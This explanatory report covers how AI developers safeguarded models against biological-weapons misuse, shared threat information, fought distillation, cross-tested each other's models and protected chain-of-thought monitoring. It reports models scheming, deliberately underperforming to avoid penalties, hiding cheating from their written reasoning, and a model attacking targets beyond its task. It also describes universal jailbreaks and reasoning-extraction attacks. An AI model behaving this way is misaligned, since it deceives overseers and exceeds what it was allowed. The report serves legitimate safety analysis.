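Biological weapons were the first danger for which several developers had to put their safety policies into practice. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model under extra safeguards because they could not rule out that it would seriously help someone trying to make such a weapon. xAI reported filters against the same danger in August, and Meta reached a similar finding in 2026. None of these companies claimed to have shown that its model would help a weapon-maker succeed.

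### Ninety days in 2025

Anthropic was the first to act, preparing its ASL-3 protections for its next leading model before it had proof that they were necessary. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be well below this threshold, but it saw enough progress to expect that a successor might cross it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to CBRN weapons, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to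 May 22. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further tests put the model below the threshold.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticizes the company for dropping a commitment in its 2023 policy to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It says Anthropic had published no such definition when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced that scheme.

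OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on June 18, described the company's biological safeguards and announced a biodefence summit for July. On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and runs code for its user, and treated it as "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the test for that level. OpenAI applied the level anyway because its earlier models were already close to meeting the test, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough. Specialists from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gave the agent ten difficult questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's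 earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts thought the agent could do days of research in minutes, but that its errors could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

Google followed on August 1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an early-warning level for CBRN risk and that the company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the full threshold. Eight internal and seven external experts had tested it on specific scenarios and estimated that it gave substantially more help than web searches with some parts of an attack. Their judgement was one of the main reasons for the finding.

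xAI started from further behind. In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) listed filters among the safeguards it might use and left its thresholds for a later version. On July 17, Fortune (2025) reported on the absence of a safety report for xAI's new model, Grok 4. The report came on August 20. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model scored between 60% and 71% on a test of practical virology on which human experts score 22%, and xAI had put narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products. It did not say when it had switched them on.

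Meta reported a comparable finding for Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concluded that the model's chemical and biological abilities had probably reached Meta's "high risk" category before safeguards, and that the remaining risk with safeguards was acceptable. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the next version in July.

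| Date and model | Trigger | Safeguards | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025: Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Better results on weapons-related tests | Biological classifiers, monitoring, exemptions for vetted users, weight security | Account of design and testing, with no error rates in the activation report |
| July 17, 2025: OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Gradual gains from models already near the High level | Two-stage classifiers, account bans, planned vetted access, weight security | Error rates, results of attacks by outsiders, test with novices |
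| August 1, 2025: Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early-warning level reached | Protections in and around the model, monitoring, account limits, weight security | Detailed ability tests, outline of safeguards without figures on how well they work |
| August 20, 2025: xAI, Grok 4 | Scores above human experts | Instructions to refuse, narrow filters | Refusal rates for the whole system, none for the filters alone |
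| April 2026: Meta, Muse Spark | "High risk" likely before safeguards | Several layers of protection | Risk assessment, with tests before and after protections |

### How the safeguards work

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all began by asking biosecurity experts where someone trying to make a biological weapon would get stuck. The process is slow, demands skill and often fails, so anyone relying on a model would have to consult it many times over weeks or months. The companies could therefore leave isolated facts that anyone can look up largely unrestricted, and concentrate on preventing sustained help with the hardest steps.

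The main safeguard is a classifier, a second AI model that screens what users ask and what the main model answers. To train its classifiers, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into three groups, which are prohibited uses, uses that touch on dangerous subjects but may be legitimate, and clearly fine uses. The company generated artificial examples of each group and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. OpenAI uses two stages to save time. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a slower reasoning model checks whether the content is safe to show. The system screens the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer.

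Attackers try to get past these defences with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions. The companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions. Someone who needs help for months could keep using a universal jailbreak, but would get little use from a trick that extracts one answer.

Companies also monitor accounts for misuse. Google's automated system searches past conversations, and human reviewers, including CBRN experts, examine what it flags. OpenAI bans offenders, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may inform the police in extreme cases. To test this process, OpenAI ran two days of its own testers' traffic through its monitoring system without exempting them. The system sent every active tester to human review, and OpenAI's staff banned their accounts.

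Some researchers have good reasons to ask questions that a filter would block. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from certain classifiers after checking their legitimacy, basic security and record as customers. OpenAI planned a similar programme for biodefence and the life sciences, under which the model would discuss research with both peaceful and harmful uses but still refuse to help with weapons.

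These safeguards offer no protection if someone steals the model's weights and runs it without the filters. Anthropic's announcement *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which shares its title with a longer report, describes more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which slows theft because the weights are so large. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a thief would need more than nine days to send out a one-terabyte model, which would give the security team time to notice.

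### What the filters catch and what they cost

OpenAI published the most useful figures, which cover recall (the share of relevant content that a filter catches) and precision (the share of flagged content that was correctly flagged). Its first stage recognised biology content with a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. That stage caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked, with a precision of 64.7%, so about 35 of every 100 items it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous content. Everyday traffic contains far fewer hard cases, so the error rates for ordinary users may be quite different.

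The layers protect better together than any one does alone. When biosafety specialists tried to extract dangerous material, the model's own training produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time, leaving the filters to catch the other 12.1%. If the layers' errors were unrelated, the two filters would catch about 80% of these (0.960 × 0.838), and about 2.4% of the specialists' prompts would still produce an unsafe answer. Someone who needed five such answers would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of getting all five on the first attempt. But attackers can try again, and they look for wording that defeats every layer at once. A universal jailbreak makes the layers fail together, so their error rates can no longer be multiplied to estimate the risk.

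In four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of OpenAI's agent. OpenAI patched all seven. The institute had access to OpenAI's internal policy text and its monitoring model's reasoning, which ordinary attackers lack. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three ways past some of its defences but none past all of them. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. OpenAI accepts that people may find more universal jailbreaks and relies on bans, quick fixes and rewards for people who report them.

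OpenAI also tested whether its AI agent, with safeguards on, would help novices. People without a biosafety background, many of them contractors trained in other sciences, took hour-long written tests about two dangerous biological agents. On one test, the average score was 44.7% without the AI agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none. Because the safeguards were on, the result shows little about what the underlying model could do without them.

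Companies have published less about the drawbacks of these safeguards. Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate" without giving a number, and reported that the classifiers it put into use made far fewer wrongful blocks than the research version. OpenAI's expert testers flagged 25 cases in which the agent was needlessly cautious about harmless biology. Google found that Deep Think was 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while staying safe, and attributed this to a tendency to refuse harmless requests. But that figure covers all subjects, so it doesn't measure the effect of the CBRN protections alone.

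A year later, the trade-off between blocking dangerous requests and completing legitimate ones was still steep. LatchBio, a company that tests AI systems on biological work, compared several models on routine research tasks and on 46 tasks that hid a danger in apparently ordinary files. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model exceeded 50% on both. xAI had an obvious interest in publicising this comparison. It also considers refusing useful research as serious a risk as helping an attacker, and a company with that view will set its filters more loosely than one that puts catching dangerous requests first.

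### Agreement on the question, separate work on the answer

The companies came closest to an agreement in the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). In May 2025, the FMF's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* described an emerging consensus on a core threshold, the point at which a model gives significant help to non-experts. It drew on discussions among member companies and biosafety specialists. In July, the FMF's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* categorised the available safeguards and noted that developers had committed to researching, implementing, validating and sharing such measures. The FMF had also organised an expert meeting that informed Anthropic's understanding of the threat. Neither the FMF's documents nor the companies' own reports describe an agreement to install a particular filter, reach a certain recall or act by a certain date.

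OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have developed their safeguards mostly independently. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent only eight weeks after Anthropic announced ASL-3, but said its protections had taken more than a year to develop, so it could hardly have built and tested all of them in response to Anthropic. Each company reported that its own tests had prompted it to act, and it is not surprising that rivals with similar models reached that point within a few months of each other.

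Other developers could have borrowed parts of the design. Anthropic's researchers had published their method for building classifiers earlier in 2025, and the company hoped its activation report would help others in the industry attempting similar protections. *Risky Business*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, recommended OpenAI's approach as a model for other developers.

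Shared advisers explain some of the resemblance between developers' safeguards better than copying or coincidence does. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all name SecureBio in their documents, and the last three used versions of its virology test. All four organise their defences around the same idea, the bottleneck or critical step. This resembles the spread of professional norms that DiMaggio and Powell described. A drawback of sharing advisers is that if SecureBio's test overstates how much a model would help a real attacker, several companies will overestimate the danger together.

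xAI is the likeliest case of copying. It went from a draft with unfilled thresholds to working filters in six months, while rivals published their designs and the press asked about its missing report. Its August framework credits outside experts and "industry peers", without naming the peers. By the end of the year, xAI (2025) was also citing FMF best practices for testing models by attack, although it was not a member. The FMF's guidance had reached a company that had promised the FMF nothing.

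A biological filter seems to fit the assurance game, but Anthropic went ahead alone. The main reason was probably its own policy, which required ASL-3 protections for any model that Anthropic could not show was far enough below the threshold. The filters were also so narrow that they did not affect most customers. And every developer has its own reason to keep its models from helping to cause an epidemic, whatever its competitors do.

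### Thresholds, disclosure and open weights

The thresholds are similar but not interchangeable. Anthropic's refers to people with basic technical training, and OpenAI's refers to novices. Google's is whether a model substantially increases the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. In its August framework, xAI (2025) instead set a limit on answers to restricted questions. This tests a model's safeguards rather than its underlying ability, so a very dangerous model with good filters would pass.

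Meta's original threshold was the most permissive in one respect. In version 1.1 of its framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that greatly helps an attacker might therefore stay below the threshold if a rival's model already gives the same help. In the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is whether the model would contribute substantially. This is closer to the other companies' tests and does not depend on what is already available.

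Companies also disclosed very different amounts. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on the 2025 reports, credited Anthropic and OpenAI with a reasonable outline of their classifiers and decent evidence that they work. It found almost no such detail from Google, which did not state that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers, and it called xAI's claims dubious. Outside checks also varied. British and American government testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards before release, whereas Google's own Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case for Deep Think. Outsiders could not use the published results to compare the strength of the companies' filters because each company had used its own test questions.

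Safeguards differ most between models that a company runs on its own computers and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Classifiers, account bans and vetted access work only when users must go through the company to reach the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without filters and retrain it not to refuse. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, as Google does in part, but it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offered Muse Spark inside its own Meta AI service, where it could apply filters. If any developer releases an open-weight model that gives as much biological help as the filtered ones, it weakens every other company's safeguards. Preventing misuse would then depend more on defences outside the AI industry, such as screening orders for synthetic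 DNA.

### From novices to experts

OpenAI then applied the same High-level precautions to the reasoning version of GPT-5, again without definitive evidence that it would help a novice. OpenAI later extended them to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of its "Instant" models to receive them.

Anthropic meanwhile shifted its attention towards more capable attackers. Its policy now has two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. OpenAI had already added experts working with known agents to its list of concerns in 2025, although its High threshold refers only to novices. This change matters for filters because experts ask fewer suspicious-looking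 questions and can spot a model's mistakes.

Hong and colleagues reported the best direct evidence about novices in February 2026, nine months after the first safeguards. In their randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

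The trial's result counts against the view that 2025 models could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It also suggests that written tests exaggerate the danger, since models that outscored experts on virology questions did not help more novices complete the practical work. OpenAI's experts had warned that inexperienced users would still lack laboratory skills and judgement. But too few participants succeeded for the trial to settle the matter. A rough 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a fifth of the rate without AI to nearly three times that rate, so AI could still double novices' chances of success. The trial also did not test experts or 2026 models.

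Anthropic and OpenAI had justified their safeguards by saying they could not rule out that their models would help someone make biological weapons, and a trial of this size does not rule that out either. A modest filter can be worth having even if the chance of an enormous loss is small. The case for safeguards that block useful research is weaker, and it would weaken further if larger trials kept finding no effect. Anthropic said from the start that it might withdraw its protections if the evidence allowed. The companies have not agreed on how much evidence that would take, so each can interpret the next trial in its own way and relax its filters without breaking a promise to the others.

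## What rival companies exchange: threat reports, model tests and a training norm

Developers built most of their biological filters separately, but they also coordinate directly. They share warnings about attacks, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Some also avoid a training method that would make a model's reasoning less informative to the people supervising it. Companies give up little by sharing warnings and more by letting a rival test their models. They may give up the most by avoiding the training method, because that limits how they build their models.

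### Warnings about attacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that every member firm had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a working jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and a report might identify a suspected attacker or list technical signs of the attack. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

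Companies probably find it hardest to share information about capabilities of concern. A company that reports a jailbreak reveals a weakness it will want to fix anyway, but if it reports that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, rivals also learn how far ahead the company is.

The FMF had already tried a simpler version. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on how attackers were using its models, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other firms. Over the year before the announcement, it also worked with members' experts and lawyers to define what the firms could share and to arrange legal protections.

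Only the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) receive the information, so xAI and the Chinese developers do not. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security. A company may use a rival's report to strengthen a filter, design a test, look for the same flaw in its own systems or generate training data that closes a known safety gap. It may not use the report simply to make a better product. The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law.

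The agreement does not replace reporting to the authorities. In slides for a government workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. It wants to keep sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting because companies will share less if a confidential warning to a rival can trigger a legal duty to report. That concern is reasonable, but the separation means that six companies can know about a near miss while regulators do not.

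The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses, and datasets for testing the responses. The Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers next. In May, it said the first year had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but did not describe them.

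In June 2026, the FMF's executive director testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) said the FMF had set up the first mechanism of its kind for sharing information about frontier AI threats, but he gave no figures on its use. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to publish information that companies volunteer. He also recommended strengthening existing channels instead of building new ones, a position that favours the FMF.

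Felstead observed in 2025 that very few details of how the sharing works were public, and the later documents add little. Outsiders cannot tell whether members exchange warnings every day or twice a year, or whether one company supplies most of them. There is good reason to keep the contents of the warnings secret, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the FMF could, at little risk, publish the number of warnings or the typical delay between finding a flaw and telling the other members.

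These figures matter because the arrangement invites free-riding. Suppose that each of the six members finds ten different jailbreaks a year, and that half of each company's jailbreaks also work on any given rival's model. If everyone shares, each member learns of 25 useful jailbreaks from the other five. A member that sends nothing still receives 25, and avoids the work and embarrassment of reporting its own. The other members can threaten to stop sharing with a company that contributes nothing, but they would struggle to tell whether it had found no jailbreaks or had found ten and kept quiet.

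### When the threat is to the companies themselves

In 2026, the members began to use the same channel against a threat to their own businesses, adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make small, inexpensive versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls distillation adversarial when an outsider does it covertly, often in breach of the stronger model's terms of use. The most valuable material is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which companies usually hide from users.

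The issue had been prominent since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether it had improperly taken data from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 the American companies raised the issue publicly within two weeks of one another. Google's threat researchers published a report on February 12, the date of OpenAI's letter to a House committee. On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, and the FMF released its brief on distillation the same day. The matching dates suggest that Anthropic and the FMF coordinated.

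Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so it said the companies used resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly by press time.

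More accusations followed in September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a July attempt to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, as well as a new Anthropic report on Moonshot. The table shows the scale of the activity, including averages calculated from the companies' figures.

| Reported by | Suspected source | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
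|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | One or more operators, with people linked to Moonshot at the core | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

Some accounts must have been much busier than average, but four requests from one customer would not normally attract attention. A company finds the campaign by noticing that thousands of accounts share a payment method, a network address or a style of question. If OpenAI discovers that a reseller is running fraudulent accounts and tells Anthropic, Anthropic can look for the same reseller among its own customers. Anthropic reported that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their platforms, which helped it decide whom to accuse.

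Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6 that the three rivals were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a longer version of the report, adds that OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. Anthropic had already written in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In September, OpenAI shared what it had learned about the July campaign with the FMF and government channels.

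Whether distillation belongs in a safety agreement depends on why it is dangerous. The FMF argues that a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a statement from November, gives the example of a copied model that helps with cyberattacks when the original would have refused. Meserole told Congress that the danger is greater when someone releases the copy openly, because anyone can then use it without restrictions. Members may use shared information only for safety and security, so they need such an argument to justify using the channel against a commercial rival.

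The argument is plausible, but it applies to any capable model with weak safeguards, however its developer trained it. The danger distillation adds depends on how much it improved the Chinese models, and the three American companies had not yet provided evidence of that, according to Hindustan Times. In July, Moonshot denied that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI acknowledged that the attempts it detected that month had not necessarily succeeded.

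The companies also have money at stake. A person familiar with American officials' findings told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley developers billions of dollars in profit a year. Anthropic used its February post to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported.

Companies share more in public when they are the victims. They have named suspects, described methods and published numbers about distillation, while the FMF has said almost nothing specific about warnings on biological or cyber misuse. This difference may not reflect what members share in private. A company gains sympathy by announcing that a foreign competitor has copied its model, but it gains nothing by announcing that its biological filter has failed. The public record would therefore contain more about distillation even if members privately shared both kinds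 of information equally.

Bloomberg's sources said that companies still shared only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, and Meserole singled out distillation as an area where guidance would be especially valuable. A regulator has more reason to question rivals who discuss how to shut out a cheaper competitor than rivals who exchange jailbreak reports, which look like ordinary security work. The companies' commercial interest in stopping distillation therefore makes them eager to share information about it, but also makes sharing legally riskier.

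The American government has mostly encouraged the sharing. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre, partly to deal with distillation. According to Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata*, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA have accused six Chinese companies of illicit distillation over nearly two years. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Chinese developers would benefit as much as anyone from warnings about unfamiliar dangers, but the dispute could make it harder to bring them into any exchange about biological or cyber risks.

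Defences against distillation can also spread without a private channel. Independent researchers found a weakness that exposed hidden reasoning in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reported it to all three. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attack. OpenAI described its improved protections in its November statement, partly to help other developers strengthen theirs. In its own automated tests, the average success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

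### Testing a rival's models

A company takes a larger risk by letting a competitor test its models than by passing on a warning, because the competitor may find something embarrassing and publish it. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Both published their results at the same time, on August 27, so neither could wait to see how harsh the other had been.

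*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, reported wrongdoing on their own initiative, tried to preserve themselves or helped people cause harm. It also tested abilities that a model could use to undermine safety tests and human oversight. The scenarios were simulated. For some tests, the companies turned off safeguards outside the model, such as filters, to see how the model itself would behave.

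Neither company found a seriously misaligned model, meaning one that consistently pursued aims its developer did not intend. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* similarly reported that reasoning models from both companies resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

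OpenAI's half included a test of how models handle questions they cannot answer reliably. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined up to 70% of questions when unsure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini attempted far more questions but made up more false answers. A model that declines 70 questions out of 100 can get at most 30 wrong, but it leaves many users without help. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought his company's models should decline more often and Anthropic's less often.

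Another set of tests looked for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by deceiving the people in charge of it. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* put the average rate across the models below 25%, with reasoning models producing both the highest and the lowest rates. Some models described what they were doing in their written reasoning, while others deliberately did badly on a task to avoid a penalty. The scenarios were intentionally extreme, so these rates do not show how often the models deceive people in ordinary use.

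The exercise could not rank the two companies because each used tests it had developed in-house, probably with its own models' weaknesses in mind. The results also went out of date quickly. By late August, OpenAI had already begun to replace the tested models with GPT-5, which it reported was substantially better in areas such as flattery and invented answers (OpenAI, 2025). To catch problems before release, companies would have to test each other's unreleased models, which would reveal far more to a competitor.

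Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude for competitive purposes. Researchers at both companies still wanted to continue testing. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the tests at Anthropic, hoped they would become a regular practice, and both companies hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would do something similar.

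The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise the following year. On September 21, 2026, the news site The Information reported that they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, each company would get access through the other's API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model, and neither would keep data from the tests. The next day, Rai (2026) cautioned in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the agreement was not complete and its terms might change.

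To test a model thoroughly, a rival has to collect many of its answers, which could also serve as training material. The ban on keeping data addresses this worry, and a contract would give each company terms to enforce if it suspected the other of distillation. Felstead argues that direct relationships between developers allow binding commitments and detailed technical exchanges that a general forum does not. A contract could also help testing continue through the next commercial dispute, depending on how easily either company could cancel it.

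Both companies also planned to give independent evaluators employee-like access. These evaluators have no competing product to sell, but a rival's researchers know from their own work where a frontier model is likely to fail, and they have a strong incentive to look carefully.

### Leaving the written reasoning alone

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call its chain of thought, before it answers a difficult question. If it writes that it will rig a test instead of fixing the program it was asked to fix, a person or a second model reading the steps can catch the problem.

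The warning works only if the model's written reasoning stays informative after training. Developers improve reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and is trained to favour the attempts that score well. If the score covers only the final result, training doesn't directly reward reasoning that looks good. If the score also penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped revealing the plan.

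This concern led to a norm that developers should not reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it wrote that it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users if it wanted to use that reasoning for monitoring. This was one of its reasons for showing users a summary instead of the raw text.

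*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, argues for monitoring the reasoning that models write down. About forty researchers wrote it together, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as people from government and non-profit organisations. The paper gives two reasons to expect the written reasoning to be informative. For sufficiently hard tasks, today's models have to write down intermediate results because they cannot carry out enough consecutive steps internally. On easier tasks, models often write down their intentions even when they do not have to.

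Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile. Scoring the reasoning directly could spoil it, and a model trained enough on results alone might drift into shorthand that no person can read. New designs might also let models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The paper asked developers to measure how well a monitor can follow their models' reasoning, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train further or release a model. It recommended reading the reasoning as one layer of protection among several, and did not claim that this would catch everything.

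The authors signed as researchers, and their recommendations did not bind the companies that employed them. The training norm is a professional norm in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. It also suits the companies' interests for now. A developer that runs AI agents on its own computers wants to know when they misbehave, whatever its competitors do, and it can hide untidy or offensive reasoning from customers. In the two-company games, this benefit is mostly a private gain. OpenAI followed the norm again in August 2025 when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, explaining that it had not trained their reasoning directly, so that other developers could monitor it too.

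Even a company that supports the norm can break it by accident. Anthropic's researchers had helped write the case for the norm. In April 2026, the company disclosed in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much this had changed the way the models reasoned.

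The public learned of the error because Anthropic reported it. A customer could not have discovered it, since the scoring code is private and customers do not normally see the full reasoning. The better a company hides its models' reasoning to prevent distillation by competitors, the less independent researchers can learn about whether that reasoning remains informative. A contract for testing commercial models through an API would solve this only if it also gave the tester the raw reasoning. Evaluators with access to a company's training systems could check compliance much more directly.

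The norm's purpose will be harder to achieve if the best-performing models turn out to be those that write down less of their reasoning. Mint reported in September 2026 that recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes a question repeatedly before answering, had raised concerns because it can make a model more capable but harder to monitor. A developer could use such a design and still truthfully say that it never scores its models' reasoning. To preserve the monitoring that the norm was meant to protect, companies might have to forgo a more capable design, and a company that did so alone could fall behind its rivals.

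## Restricting models that find security flaws, and disclosing what they find

A company can usually fix a jailbreak in its own model itself. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI became good enough to find serious flaws in software and encryption that other organisations had built. Each company then had to decide who could use such a model and whom to tell about the flaws the model found. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement gave members a way to warn one another but did not settle either question.

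### Withholding a model, or part of one

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit flaws on its own in almost every piece of software the company tried, including several major encryption libraries. Early access gave the organisations a chance to fix their products before attackers had a comparable model.

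OpenAI mostly withheld particular functions. In February, it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. Under its framework, a model is High if it removes the main obstacles to attacks at scale, for example by automating the search for exploitable flaws. OpenAI applied the level as a precaution, as it had for ChatGPT agent's biological abilities. Through its vetted-access programmes, it then gave security professionals functions that it kept from other customers.

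OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in September. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen some of the safeguards later, through a programme called Daybreak.

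Results the UK AI Security Institute published on September 28 help explain why OpenAI judged the risk to be new. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack nobody had requested, reaching targets outside its task through software those targets relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

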